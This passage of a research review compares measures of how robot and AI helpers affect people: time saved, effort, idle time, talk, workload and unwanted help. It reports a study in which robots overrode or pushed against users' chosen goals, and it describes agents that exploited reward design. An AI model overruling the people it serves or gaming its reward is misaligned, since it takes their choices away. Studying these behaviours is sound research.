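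The robots' slow decisions probably matter too. On the team's hardware, the large model took 4.55 seconds per decision and the small one took 0.53 seconds. In the simulated tests, the large model made about 15 decisions per episode and the small one about 13, for a total wait of roughly 69 seconds and 7 seconds. With a model playing the person, the two robots took nearly the same number of steps, 3,295 and 3,229, but with real people the gap grew to 824 steps. This is probably because time keeps passing for a real person while the robot decides, whereas a simulated test can count steps without counting this delay. *PARTNR* also attributes the small-model robot's advantage with people to its faster decisions.

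A slow robot can delay someone who ignores it only if it is holding up something she needs. Suppose the robot has gone to take the candles off the table, and the person is standing there with the plates. She can't put them down until the candles are gone, so she has to wait whenever the robot pauses to plan. She may also leave the cups for the robot because it seems to be heading towards them, then discover much later that they are still in the cupboard.

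The rule for ending an episode could also add some delay. In the automated tests, an episode normally ends only when both agents declare they are done. If the human study used the same rule, a robot that was slow to decide that nothing was left to do would have added steps after the work was finished.

### Faster in Habitat 3.0

The human study in *Habitat 3.0* used a simpler task. Thirty people each did ten episodes alone and ten with each of two robots, 900 episodes in all. In each episode, the goal was to move two objects from their starting positions to their targets. The robot knew these positions in advance, and markers on the screen pointed the person towards the objects.

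The researchers trained both robots by trial and error. The *single-partner robot* learned alongside one simulated person, who was learning too. The *varied-partner robot* learned with three simulated people, one who moved the first object, one who moved the second, and one who moved both.

To limit practice effects, the researchers didn't give anyone the same episode both alone and with a robot, and they varied the order of the three conditions across participants. They estimated the average number of steps in each condition with a statistical model that accounted for differences in people's speed and homes' difficulty.

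| | Alone | Single-partner robot | Varied-partner robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,253 | 937 | 1,015 |
| 95% interval | 1,021 to 1,533 | 763 to 1,147 | 826 to 1,243 |
| Speedup | 0 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| Objects moved by the robot | - | 36% | 44% |
| Episodes with a collision | 0% | 12% | 13% |

The wide intervals overlap, but most of their width probably comes from differences between people and between homes, which affect all three conditions. In the direct comparisons, people were significantly faster with either robot than alone (p < 0.0001). The difference between the robots was not quite significant (p = 0.053), so it is not clear that the robot that moved fewer objects saved more time.

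Every episode with a real person succeeded. With unfamiliar simulated partners, the single-partner robot had succeeded only 51% of the time, with a speedup of 0.06. It had learned to go for one object, and if its partner went for the same one, the pair usually failed. The varied-partner robot had succeeded 72% of the time, with a smaller speedup. A designer who looked only at success in simulation would have chosen the varied-partner robot, but its higher success rate disappeared with real people.

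People adapted to these robots the same way they had adapted to the random-goal helper. They worked out which object the robot was going for and changed their plan, or moved aside to let it pass. These robots had the right goal, so adapting made the team faster, whereas with the random-goal helper it only prevented a deadlock. For example, a person who sees the robot heading for one object can take the other.

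About one episode in eight included a collision, which lowers the speedup score only through the steps lost. In another simulated test, *Habitat 3.0* removed the small movements forwards, backwards and to the side that the robot used to make way for its partner. The robot then finished faster and succeeded more often, but collided much more. Speedup alone would favour this robot, though a person sharing a narrow kitchen with it might prefer one that gives way.

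### Do newer helpers still slow people down?

The *PARTNR* results date from November 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since then. A newer model might track its partner better, but it could still help less if it takes longer to answer. With real people, the robot using a small model beat one using a model nine times the size, partly because it was faster. The untrained models in *MindZero* produced small positive speedups, but these are weak evidence that newer models would speed up real people, because the partner was simulated and a planner chose the actions.

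A more recent human study by Kang and colleagues (2026) can't show whether the slowdown persists, because it has no solo baseline. One person working alone couldn't finish the *Moving Out* maps that had large items. The 32 participants played 12 maps, with two rounds per map for each of the two helpers. One helper was the standard imitation agent, and the other also predicted the results of its possible actions.

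The study still shows what goes wrong. Kang and colleagues inspected the games and found three failures, all at higher rates for the imitation helper than for the predicting one. The helper held on to an item instead of passing it over (80% versus 34%), went for small items when the person was struggling with a large one (69% versus 56%), or reached an item but failed to grasp it (91% versus 48%). The predicting helper also got significantly higher helpfulness ratings, and the time spent waiting for a partner to help with large items was about a third lower.

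The gap between the two helpers was wider with real people. With simulated partners that Kang and colleagues had trained on other people's games, the completion rate was 26% for the imitation helper and 30% for the predicting one. With real people, the rates were 39% and 65%. As in the earlier studies, the simulated test ranked the helpers correctly but was a poor guide to the size of the difference.

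So the slowdown in *PARTNR* may or may not persist with today's helpers. To find out, researchers would have to repeat its human study with a newer model, again including people working alone.

### What decides whether people finish sooner?

*Habitat 3.0* and *PARTNR* are useful to compare because *PARTNR* used the *Habitat 3.0* simulator and a simulated version of the same robot, Boston Dynamics' Spot. The table shows how their tasks and robots differed.

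| | *Habitat 3.0* | *PARTNR* |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Move two objects | 4.7 conditions on average, sometimes in a set order |
| How the robot got the goal | Exact coordinates | A sentence in everyday language |
| Objects at the start | Positions given | Agents had to search |
| What chose the robot's actions | A network trained with partners | A language model |
| Speedup with people | 0.23 and 0.34 | -0.12 and -0.29 |

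The two studies differ in all of these ways at once, so any of them could explain the change of sign. Comparisons within one study are better evidence, because the people, tasks and homes stay the same.

Knowing the person's goal helps, but it isn't always enough. In *Watch-And-Help*, the planner helper and the random-goal helper had the same skills, and people did better with the planner, which had inferred the goal. The *PARTNR* robots were given the goal in writing and still slowed people down. A robot can know that the plates have to go on the table without knowing which plate the person is about to pick up, and in *PARTNR* the robots also had to find the objects first.

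Fast decisions matter too, at least in *PARTNR*. The two robots differed in training as well as decision speed, but they finished tasks almost equally fast with a simulated partner, so the gap between them with real people is hard to explain except by decision speed. Decision time is hardly an issue in *Watch-And-Help*, where the planner takes about 0.05 seconds to replan and the person picks one action per step from a menu.

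The effect of unreliable skills is harder to isolate with real people than in simulation. In simulation, replacing the robot's perfect grasping and walking with learned skills cut success from 78% to 42% in *Habitat 3.0* and from 73% to 57% in *PARTNR*, where it also nearly doubled the number of steps. The robots in the *Habitat 3.0* human study apparently had the perfect skills, so its speedups may be too optimistic for a robot that sometimes drops things. *Moving Out* also suggests that unreliable skills make a robot less helpful, since the helper with fewer failed handovers and grasps was much more useful to people.

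None of these studies measured how much attention people gave to the helper. A person who isn't sure whether the robot will bring the forks may keep looking over to check, and in a simulator that runs in real time, each look uses up steps. The trust ratings in *Watch-And-Help* are the closest evidence, but Puig and colleagues collected them after the trial and didn't relate them to how often people stopped to check. A researcher could estimate the lost time by comparing people working alongside a motionless robot with people working alongside one that walks around, keeps out of the way and moves no objects. Any extra time in the second group would come from watching the robot or stepping around it.

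## Does finishing sooner mean the person did less work?

Speedup depends on how long it takes to set the table, not on how much of that time the person spends working. Suppose she again needs 100 steps to set the table for two by herself and is busy in all of them. With helper X, the table is ready after 60 steps, and she works in all 60. With helper Y, it is ready after 90 steps, but she works in only 30 of them.

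| | Alone | Helper X | Helper Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps until the table is ready | 100 | 60 | 90 |
| Steps in which the person acts | 100 | 60 | 30 |
| Steps in which she does nothing | 0 | 0 | 60 |
| Speedup | - | 0.67 | 0.11 |
| Active steps saved | - | 40 | 70 |

X gives six times the speedup of Y, but Y saves her 70 steps of work and X saves her only 40. Someone whose guests are already at the door would choose X, and someone with a bad back would probably choose Y.

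Time and effort can also move in opposite directions. A slow robot that sets the whole table in 150 steps while she reads has a speedup of -0.33, but it saves her all 100 steps of work. Cooking pasta alone takes her 100 steps, 40 of which she spends waiting for the water to boil. If a helper puts the water on early but keeps asking her questions, she might finish in 70 steps and be busy for 65 of them. The speedup is 0.43, but she has done five more steps of work than she would have alone.

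*PARTNR* reports the share of subtasks a robot takes over, but that doesn't measure the person's effort either, because she can spend longer on the subtasks she keeps. Counting her active steps is better but still rough, because lifting a stack of plates counts the same as lifting a fork, and the count leaves out the thinking she does while standing still.

### Rest or waiting

Research on human-robot teamwork uses several measures of *fluency*, or how smoothly two agents work together. *Human idle time* is the share of the task in which the person does nothing, and *robot idle time* is the same for the robot. *Concurrent activity* is the share in which both act at once. *Functional delay* is the time between the end of one agent's action and the start of the other's, as a share of the whole task. If the robot takes the candles off the table and the person puts the plates down five steps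 later, those five steps count as functional delay. The delay is negative when the actions overlap.

Suppose helpers X and Y both work without a break. Human idle time is 0% with X and 67% with Y, while concurrent activity is 100% with X and 33% with Y. X therefore looks better on fluency, because the 60 steps in which Y leaves the person with nothing to do count as wasted time.

Freedman and colleagues list human idle time among earlier measures of teams, on the grounds that a team is more efficient when its members are less idle. But their list includes *free time*, which robot designers want to increase, and *neglect tolerance*, how well a robot keeps performing without a person's involvement. Whether an idle step is good or bad for the person depends on whether she can use it for something else.

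Suppose the person does her 30 steps of work with helper Y at the start, then reads for 60 steps. On another evening, she puts down one object, waits two steps for the helper to get out of the way, puts down the next, and so on. The speedup, active steps and idle time are the same on both evenings, but her longest unbroken idle period is 60 steps on the first and two on the second.

*Waiting time* in the *Moving Out* benchmark is a narrower measure. Kang and colleagues define it as the time an agent waits for the other to help with a large item. An agent waiting at one end of a sofa is clearly not resting. With real people, the predicting helper's waiting-time score was about a third lower than the imitation helper's. With simulated partners whose behaviour the helpers had not seen in training, the scores were much closer, at 0.39 and 0.42.

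The definition seems to cover waiting by either agent, so a helper waiting for the person would raise the score as much as a person waiting for the helper. The person probably did some of the waiting, since a common failure was the helper going for small items while the person struggled with a large one. But the score alone can't show that the person waited less.

### Whose steps does the count include?

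*Assistance Without Interruption* presents its steps-saved score, HumanStepSaved, as a direct measure of the human effort saved. But the definition doesn't specify whose steps count in the run with the robot, so it's unclear whether a higher score means the person did less work.

The savings from helpers X and Y depend on which steps are counted. If only the person's steps count, X saves 40 and Y saves 70. If the length of the run counts, X saves 40 and Y saves 10. If the steps of both agents count and both helpers work without a break, each run totals 120 steps, so each helper adds 20 steps instead of saving any.

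The benchmark's rules make the first two readings more alike than they would be elsewhere. The simulated human follows a script, such as finding a tomato, washing it, fetching a knife and cutting it. The robot must never interrupt her or take a space or object she needs, and it does its own work alongside hers or between her steps. If she never waits for the robot, she is active at every step of the run, so the two counts are equal.

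Across seven test tasks, the benchmark's own method saved an average of 29.4 steps, compared with 20.1 for the next best method and 9.9 for GPT-4 with a plain prompt. Methods that more often chose the action human annotators had marked as right generally saved more steps. The benchmark's own method chose that action in 81% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 45%.

The paper describes this kind of help as adding no mental load, but that is a rule for the robot's behaviour, not a finding about people. A scripted human doesn't have to notice that the knife is already on the counter, whereas a real person might look for it in the drawer. In one demonstration, a physical robot placed a rubbish bin beside a person working on an apple, so the person didn't have to find one. That seems useful, but the demonstrations didn't measure workload either.

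### What talking costs

Answering a helper is work too, and so is listening to it. Ying, Jha and colleagues (2024), in *GOMA*, built a helper that speaks only when it expects the message to change what its partner does. The helper estimates how likely the person is to take each possible next action, given what she knows now and given what she would know after the message. It then scores the message as follows:

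`value = KL(plan after the message, plan before it) - C`

*KL* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and *C* is a fixed penalty for speaking. Suppose the person is looking for plates and has a 90% chance of going to the cupboard and a 10% chance of going to the coffee table. If the helper says that the plates are on the coffee table, the chances reverse, and the divergence is 1.76. If it says where the napkins are and she doesn't need napkins, her plan stays the same and the divergence is 0. The message then has a value of -*C*, which is less than the value of 0 for silence, so the helper stays quiet. The helper uses the same rule to decide whether to ask a question, except that the plan that has to change is its own.

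Ying and colleagues score the result with a *total cost*, which in a cooking game is:

`total cost = steps taken + number of messages + penalty for food that went cold`

This cost is for the whole team. It counts every step in the episode, whatever the person was doing, and counts a message the same whether she or the helper sent it. A 90-step episode therefore adds the same amount to the cost whether the person works for 30 steps or all 90.

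| Helper in the cooking game | Total cost |
|---|---|
| Speaks when a message would change a plan | 58.06 |
| Never speaks | 65.05 |
| Reports every finished subtask and regularly asks about progress | 72.00 |

The helper that reported everything did worse than a silent one, so the penalty for its messages outweighed their benefit. The selective helper's episodes took 46.76 steps on average, with a penalty of 7.85 for cold food. The rest of its score implies about 3.5 messages per episode. The penalty per message would have to be about three steps instead of one before this helper did worse than the silent one, so its advantage doesn't depend much on the exact penalty. But the partner in these runs was a program, so the results don't account for messages annoying a person.

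Ying and colleagues also ran a study with 12 people in a simulated home. One helper mentioned objects at random whenever the person didn't know where those objects were. With a simulated partner, this helper did slightly better than a silent one, because a few of its many messages happened to be useful. With real people it did no better, because they stopped paying attention after too many irrelevant remarks. They also rated it as talking more than necessary. A simulated partner that reads every message can therefore make a talkative helper look more useful than it would be with a person.

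### Questions that people disliked but could handle

Mannem, Macke and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the Cost of Interruptions in Human-Robot Teaming*, studied how much a robot's question hinders a busy person. Each of 30 participants, all aged 18 to 22, walked to a station while trying to remember ten words, such as names of cities. The robot had to bring the pen for that station. While the person was walking, the robot asked where they were going. On arrival, the person wrote down the words.

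The robot either named a whole station, asked about one of the shapes on its label, or asked the open question "What station are you going to?" It asked from 1.2, 3, 4.2 or 5 metres away. Each person did one control trial without a question and then 15 trials with one, for a total of 450 trials with a question.

The questions had almost no effect on memory. People recalled 75.3% of the words in the control trial and between 74.9% and 75.8% in the various question conditions. The largest difference from the control is a twentieth of a word, or about 0.03 standard deviations. Only one of 27 comparisons with the control trial was significant, which is about what chance would produce. In that one, the share of written words that were correct fell from 97.9% to 95.7% when the robot asked from 5 metres away. The figures don't show a reliable drop in recall, though Mannem and colleagues summarise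 them as a slight deterioration.

That doesn't rule out a modest drop. Each person did only one control trial, so the control average is uncertain by roughly half a word in either direction. The test also couldn't detect a loss of time, because a metronome set everyone's walking pace at one metre every five seconds.

People rated the robot as significantly less helpful in every question condition than in the control trial (p < 0.01). They found it significantly more distracting only when it asked from 5 metres away or asked the open question, and their comfort didn't change significantly. Mannem and colleagues don't give an effect size for each comparison, but say that the differences were "often less than one point" on a five-point scale. One point is about one standard deviation of the ratings, so the effects could be anywhere from trivial to fairly large.

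The control trial always came first, so boredom after many similar trials could explain some of the drop in helpfulness ratings. The robot also brought the right pen regardless of the person's answer, because an operator was driving it along a fixed route. A robot that asked was therefore no more useful to participants than one that already knew, so they could reasonably rate it as less helpful.

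In a home, a helper's question can save the person more work than it takes to answer. Suppose the helper is 70% sure that the person wants water glasses, and bringing the wrong ones would add 20 steps to her work. Asking saves her six steps on average, and answering takes her two. If the helper is 90% sure, asking saves two steps and answering still takes two, so the helper might as well go ahead without asking. The study suggests also counting the irritation of being asked, but it doesn't show how much to add, because the people in it got nothing in return for their answers.

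### How demanding the task feels

Researchers usually measure felt workload with a questionnaire. The best known is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), from the 1980s. After a task, the person rates mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and her own performance from 0 to 100. On the performance scale, 0 is perfect and 100 is failure. The simplest score is the average of the six ratings. The ratings below are invented, for a person who has set the table with helpers X and Y.

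| Scale | Helper X | Helper Y |
|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 25 | 70 |
| Physical demand | 50 | 15 |
| Time pressure | 45 | 20 |
| Performance | 20 | 20 |
| Effort | 45 | 30 |
| Frustration | 25 | 55 |
| Average | 35 | 35 |

With Y, she moved very little but had to watch the helper, and the averages don't show this difference. In the full version of the questionnaire, she also chooses which scale in each of the 15 possible pairs contributed more to her workload, and each scale's weight is the number of times she chose it. If she chose mental demand five times, frustration four, effort three, performance two, time pressure once and physical demand never, the score would be about 30 for X and 48 for Y. Y saves her more active steps than X, but she would find it more tiring.

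Mannem and colleagues didn't measure workload this way. They adapted five statements from a questionnaire about computer systems, covering whether the robot was helpful, whether its question was distracting, and how comfortable the person felt. Those ratings show whether people liked the robot's behaviour, but someone can dislike a question that takes little effort to answer, so the memory test and the ratings could easily give different results.

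### Success per second of effort

A helper can save time, save effort or raise the success rate, and dividing one of these measures by another combines them into a single score. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculated how many percentage points of success a robot achieved per second of the person's effort. The paper's robot, MICoBot, talks with the person about who should do each step of a job. Eighteen people each did one of three household jobs twice, once with MICoBot and once with a baseline robot that used a language model to divide the work. They sat on a sofa and were free to do their own work until the robot asked for help.

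| Job | MICoBot: success | Effort (s) | Ratio | Baseline: success | Effort (s) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour a package into a bowl | 100% | 48.0 | 2.1 | 83% | 36.7 | 2.3 |
| Assemble a toy car | 67% | 197.3 | 0.3 | 0% | 20.8 | 0 |
| Pack a gift box | 67% | 37.5 | 1.8 | 0% | 12.5 | 0 |
| All three | 78% | 94.3 | 0.83 | 28% | 23.3 | 1.19 |

The baseline has a better overall ratio of average success to average effort than MICoBot, 1.19 against 0.83, although it never finished two of the three jobs. Yu and colleagues point out that its lead comes from the first job. Averaging the ratios for the three jobs instead puts MICoBot ahead, 1.4 to 0.77.

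The toy car explains most of this. The robot can't do four of the car's eight steps, so the person has to, and the car accounts for 70% of all the effort people spent with MICoBot. People spent little effort on the car with the baseline because its attempts failed before they had done much. On the gift box, the baseline kept assigning the robot steps it couldn't do, such as putting on the lid or cutting the tape.

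Counting seconds per finished job shows the same thing. People spent about 84 seconds for each job finished with the baseline and 121 with MICoBot. But all five of the baseline's successes were on the easy job, where people spent 44 seconds per finished job with the baseline and 48 with MICoBot. Nearly half of people's effort with the baseline went into unfinished jobs. The ratio also leaves out the work that remains after a failure, such as putting the lid on the box.

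A helper could get a high ratio by doing almost nothing. If it asked for one second of effort and succeeded 2% of the time, its ratio would be 2, more than twice MICoBot's. Comparing success at the same level of effort avoids this problem. Yu and colleagues made this comparison using a hypothetical robot that gave the person the same share of steps as MICoBot but chose those steps at random. They assumed that the random robot's skills never failed and that its human partner always agreed to help, yet MICoBot still finished more jobs. MICoBot's advantage therefore came from asking for help with the right steps as well as from asking more often.

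Participants did 40% of the steps with MICoBot and 18% with the baseline, but 78% of them preferred MICoBot. They also rated it higher for asking for a suitable amount of help (3.6 against 2.6 out of 5). MICoBot was also far more likely to finish the job, so these results don't mean that participants enjoyed the extra work.

The effort figures appear to come from Yu and colleagues' estimate of human effort, which they call crude. It adds a language model's prediction of how long each step takes to the time needed to walk to the object, and leaves out the time people spent talking. MICoBot asked for help 2.9 times per trial and the baseline 0.9 times, so the estimate probably understates human effort more for MICoBot.

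MICoBot is also a real example of a helper like Y. Each trial lasted 20 to 30 minutes, and the person's estimated effort averaged about a minute and a half. The study didn't measure how long the task takes alone, but most people could surely fetch a bowl, a package and some scissors, cut the package open and pour it out in a few minutes. If that took four minutes alone and 20 with the robot, the speedup would be -0.8. Someone who spent most of those 20 minutes reading might still be pleased with the help.

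### The helper that does everything

MICoBot assigns each step by comparing the effort it would take the robot and the person, measured in seconds, with each of the person's seconds counted as ten of the robot's. It then divides the person's total by its estimate of the probability that she will agree. If a step would take her five seconds and MICoBot estimates an even chance that she will agree, the result is 5 × 10 / 0.5, or 100 seconds. The robot does the step itself if it expects to need less time than that, including the time it is likely to lose on failed attempts. In one trial, the estimated probability fell to 0.05 after the person refused twice, which would raise the result for the same step to 1,000 seconds. A "thank you" raised the estimated probability, so a polite person could end up doing more of the work.

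Yu and colleagues needed some weighting like this because minimising only the person's effort would give every step to the robot, including those it can't do. Freedman and colleagues had described a similar problem in 2020 for robots that can do the whole job. If only the person's actions count against the score, *normalised helpfulness* is highest only when the robot does everything. A robot built to maximise that score would act as a lackey, and the person would have a reason to be lazy and take advantage of it.

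They suggest fixing this by penalizing the person's idle steps. Suppose an active step carries a penalty of 1 and an idle step a penalty of *c*. Her total penalty is then 60 with helper X and 30 + 60*c* with Y. The table also includes a helper that does the whole job alone in 100 steps, and one that splits it evenly with her so that both work for 50 steps.

| Cost of an idle step | X | Y | Helper does everything | Even split |
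|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 50 |
| 0.25 | 60 | 45 | 25 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 60 | 90 | 100 | 50 |

When idle steps don't count, the score is the number of her active steps. When they count as much as active steps, the score is the length of the episode, as in speedup. Choosing between speedup and effort saved therefore means choosing a value for *c*, and Y is better than X whenever *c* is below 0.5.

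Freedman and colleagues say that, with a penalty for doing nothing, the robot helps most when it and the person share the work. In this example, that is true only if the penalty is high enough. At 0.25, the best helper still does everything. The threshold is 0.5 when the robot and the person work equally fast, and it falls to a third if the robot works at half her speed, because she has to sit through a much longer job.

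The weakness of the repair is that nobody knows what cost to assign to doing nothing, a doubt Freedman and colleagues raise themselves. A person who does nothing is unlikely to use energy, but she does use time. How much that matters depends on what she can do with the time, so no single value of *c* fits both evenings with helper Y. If she reads for 60 steps, *c* is close to 0 and the cost to her is about 30. If she spends those steps waiting, two at a time, for the helper to move, *c* is close to 1 and the cost is about 90.

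Active steps also differ in cost. Freedman and colleagues give the example of a delivery driver who would rather drive on the freeway than do nothing, but would rather do nothing than drive on residential streets. Suppose her cost per mile is 0.5 for driving on the freeway, 1 for sitting in the car while it drives itself, and 2 for driving on residential streets. If the car drives ten freeway miles for her, she drives ten fewer miles, but her cost rises from 5 to 10. If it drives ten residential miles instead, her cost falls from 20 to 10.

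## Would the person have approved of how the task was done?

Someone setting a table may care how a helper goes about the task. Speedup, success and cumulative reward don't measure this, because they depend only on whether all the placements were completed and at which step. Two episodes that match on both get the same scores, whatever the helper did along the way.

Suppose the person, working alone, again needs 100 steps to set the table for two, and the table is ready after 80 steps on all six evenings below. Each evening has a speedup of 0.25 and a cumulative reward of 0.68.

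| What differs | One evening | Another evening |
|---|---|---|
| Cupboards | The helper closes each door after use | The helper leaves five doors open |
| Order of work | The helper waits until she has wiped the table | The helper puts the plates down first, and she wipes around them |
| Division of work | The helper fetches the glasses and she arranges them, which she enjoys | The helper arranges the glasses and she does the fetching |

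Counting her effort wouldn't separate these evenings either, if she is busy for the same number of steps on both.

A researcher could deal with the open doors by adding entries such as `CLOSED(cupboard)` to the goal. That only works for things the researcher thinks of in advance, and it can't work for the other two rows, because the final state doesn't show the order in which the work was done or who did which part. The program would have to check those during the episode. *PARTNR* does this for order, as in the task where the candles have to come off the table before the plates go on. But its designers decide which orders matter, and the person being helped might not care about the candles.

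### Things left out of place

When Puig and colleagues removed the penalty for disturbing the home from *NOPA*'s planner, the helper was almost as fast as before but made 11.2% more unnecessary changes to the home.

The speedup hardly changed because step counting stops when the last placement holds. If the helper has left five doors open and a spare fork on the sofa, the steps the person spends dealing with them afterwards aren't counted. Suppose this cleanup takes her 15 steps, and that she leaves nothing to clear up when she works alone. Counting those steps raises her total from 80 to 95 and lowers the speedup from 0.25 to 0.05.

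It is hard to tell how much the 11.2% would matter to anyone, because Puig and colleagues don't give the number of changes behind it. The untidy helper would change about one extra object every nine episodes if the tidier helper makes one unnecessary change per episode, and about one extra object every episode if the tidier helper makes nine.

The penalty is also fairly weak. If each misplaced object counts as one unit of disturbance, putting one back earns five points minus the number of steps it takes. The helper will return a fork to a drawer three steps away, but if the drawer is six steps away, it scores higher by standing still. The ablation therefore compares a mild incentive to tidy up with none, and a stronger penalty might affect both the mess and the speed more.

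Counting changes also has a flaw, because it treats the starting state as the one the person wants. If breakfast cups are still on the counter when the episode begins, a helper that clears them away adds to the count, even though the person might be delighted.

### Help that nobody needed

*Smart Help* (2024) deals with the division of work. Its simulated person may be unable to reach high shelves, lift heavy things, or open, close or switch things on or off. Cao and colleagues count a goal as needing help only if it is beyond her abilities, and they propose two measures:

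`Helping Necessity = average over tasks of (needed goals the helper completed / all goals the helper completed) × R`

`Helping Rate = times the helper helped when help was needed / times help was needed`

Here *R* is 1 if the task was finished and 0 if it wasn't. Suppose the glasses are on a shelf the person can't reach, and she can manage everything else. Too much help lowers necessity, so a helper that brings both glasses and both forks has a necessity of 2/4, or 0.5, because she could have fetched the forks. Its helping rate is still 1. The helping rate falls when there is too little help, so a helper that brings one glass and stops has a rate of 0.5.

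In training, the helper earns 20 points for completing one of the person's goals but loses 30 if she could have completed it herself, a net loss of 10 points for unneeded help. Cao and colleagues first trained a helper without this penalty, then continued its training in two versions, one with the penalty and one without. In their example, the person wants to heat a potato but can't open the microwave. The helper trained without the penalty opens the door for her and later switches the microwave off, while the one trained with the penalty only opens the door.

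| | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 0.488 | 0.483 |
| Steps per episode | 24.4 | 24.7 |
| Helping Necessity | 0.455 | 0.498 |
| Helping Rate | 0.496 | 0.506 |

Success and length alone would slightly favor the helper that does things the person can do for herself. The timing of the penalty for unwanted help mattered more. When Cao and colleagues applied it from the start of training, the success rate was 0.181, compared with 0.419 for a helper trained equally long without it. A helper that loses points for unwanted help before it has learned to help may learn to do little.

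The necessity figures need some caution because they don't all fit the formula. A failed task contributes 0 and a finished one at most 1, so the average can't exceed the success rate. But in the right-hand column the average is 0.498 and the success rate is 0.483, and one of the planning helpers scores 0.266 with a success rate of 0.178. The published values must come from a somewhat different calculation, perhaps one without *R*.

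A bigger problem is that the test treats what a person can do as a measure of what they want. Someone who can carry plates may be glad not to, and someone who can't reach the shelf may prefer a stool to a robot. The person in these tests is a program, so the 30-point loss is a guess about how people feel. The test also leaves out the seven of 21 combinations of task and ability in which the person could finish alone, where it may be best not to help at all.

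### Order and safety as conditions of success

In *HABIT*, Song, Jeong and colleagues (2026) score physical robots on the order of their work and the safety of the person working with them. Their dataset contains 164 hours of recordings in which two robot arms and a person share a workspace. They test robots trained on it by checking each subtask a robot performs against three yes-or-no criteria. *Manipulation* means the robot achieved the physical result. *Workflow compliance* means it acted in the required order, at the right moment or on the right cue. *Human safety* means it didn't touch the person or anything in her hands.

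In one task, two trays each hold a cup and a bowl, and the person walks up to one of them with a napkin. The robot has to lift the dishes from that tray, hold them while she lays the napkin underneath, and put them back. If it lifts the dishes from the other tray, or moves before she is there, it fails on workflow even if it spills nothing.

A trial succeeds only if every subtask meets all three criteria. The napkin task has four robot subtasks, so the robot must pass 12 checks. A robot that passed each check 95% of the time, independently of the others, would succeed in only 54% of trials. The advantage of this rule is that a robot can't make up for hitting someone by being quick. But the success rate alone doesn't show whether the robot dropped a bowl or hit the person, so Song and colleagues also report typical failures, such as collisions or ignored gestures, for one task of each kind.

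Their rules can favour a slower robot. In another task, the person points to one of four containers and the robot puts a bread roll in it. The spoken instruction already names the container, so a robot that started at once could finish sooner. Song and colleagues varied how long people waited before pointing, up to 30 seconds, and the robot learned to hold still until it saw the gesture, even when the wait lasted four minutes. Scoring by number of steps would penalize the robot for all of this waiting.

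The person being helped has no say in the workflow, though. Song and colleagues introduced fixed workflows because an instruction like "clean the shelf with a duster together" was too vague, and pairs of operators who were given it varied a lot in how they divided and ordered the work. Fixing the order gave the robot consistent examples to learn from, but the variation suggests that there is no single right way to share such a job. A robot could follow its workflow perfectly and still divide the work in a way the person would never have chosen.

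### A better bottle and a less trusted robot

A helper can also know what the person wants and overrule them. In *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues (2017) had 51 people clear two bottles off a table by steering a robot arm with a joystick. Each person first chose which bottle the robot should take first. The experimenters then made the other bottle worth 11 points and the chosen one 10, to represent cases where the person's choice is a mistake, for instance because that bottle is too heavy.

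Each person did the task three times with one of three robots. The *fixed* robot always went for the better bottle and ignored the joystick. The *compliant* robot worked out which bottle the person wanted and went there. The *adaptive* robot tried to lead the person to the better bottle but gave way if they insisted.

| | Fixed | Adaptive | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18 | 16 | 17 |
| Took the better bottle at least once | 18 | 12 | 2 |
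| Trust in the robot | Lowest | 3.94 out of 5 | Highest |

The fixed robot performed best, followed by the adaptive one and then the compliant one, and both gaps were statistically significant. People trusted the adaptive robot significantly more than the fixed one (p = 0.010) and felt they collaborated better with it (p = 0.017). The adaptive and compliant robots did not differ significantly on either rating.

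The adaptive robot keeps an estimate of how likely the person is to switch to its goal. If she keeps pushing the joystick the other way, the estimate falls. The robot also loses 0.32 points for each step in which it seems to be pursuing a different goal from hers. If she never gives way, the extra point for the better bottle outweighs about three steps of disagreement but not four. Without this penalty, the robot would behave like the fixed one, since only its own movements affect the task and it could always reach the better bottle. Nikolaidis and colleagues thus penalize overruling someone, but they chose the size of the penalty themselves.

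The performance result is true almost by definition, because the experimenters gave the extra point to whichever bottle the person had rejected. The finding about trust is more informative, but it has a flaw. Nikolaidis and colleagues told people with the adaptive and compliant robots that the robot had "a mind of its own" and might not follow their inputs. People with the fixed robot got no such warning, although their robot was the one that never followed inputs, so some of them may have thought it was broken.

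It is also unclear why 12 of the 16 people with the adaptive robot switched bottles. Only one of them gave a reason unrelated to the robot, so its pushing clearly changed what people did. But they may have switched because they came to agree with it, or because resisting it wasn't worth the trouble.

### Fewer wins and happier players

Conversely, a helper can serve the person's own aims but do slightly worse on the official one. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration*, studied this in *Honor of Kings*, a video game for two teams of five. The game is very different from household work, but teammates share a clear goal, winning, and can pursue it in ways they enjoy more or less.

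Thirty experienced players voted on what they wanted from a match. Each could choose up to five goals and add their own. Winning made the top five, but the most popular goal was a high personal score. The other three were taking part in the team's fights, having highlight moments and collecting resources.

Gao and colleagues then retrained an existing agent to serve those four personal goals as well as winning. When they rewarded the agent each time the player reached a goal, it followed the player around for the whole game in simulated matches, and the team won far less often. The agent was being rewarded for goals the player would have reached anyway. So they first estimated how well a player would do alongside the original agent, and rewarded the new one only for improvements on that estimate. This *positive human gain* has the same form as steps saved, except that the baseline is the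 player with an ordinary teammate instead of the player alone.

In the test with real people, four copies of an agent joined one player, who wasn't told which kind they were.

| | Top 1% of players: original | Retrained | Top 30% of players: original | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches won | 52% | 46.7% | 34% | 30% |
| Personal score | 8.86 | 10.28 | 7.44 | 9.10 |
| Highlights | 0.53 | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
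| Share of fights joined | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Resources | 5.30 | 6.28 | 4.98 | 5.80 |

With the retrained agent, the weaker players beat the stronger players' original results on all four personal goals. After each match, players rated their teammates from 1 to 5, and the retrained agent got higher ratings for the overall experience despite the lost matches. In one example that shows why, the original agent competed with the player for a resource, while the retrained agent helped more by leaving it alone.

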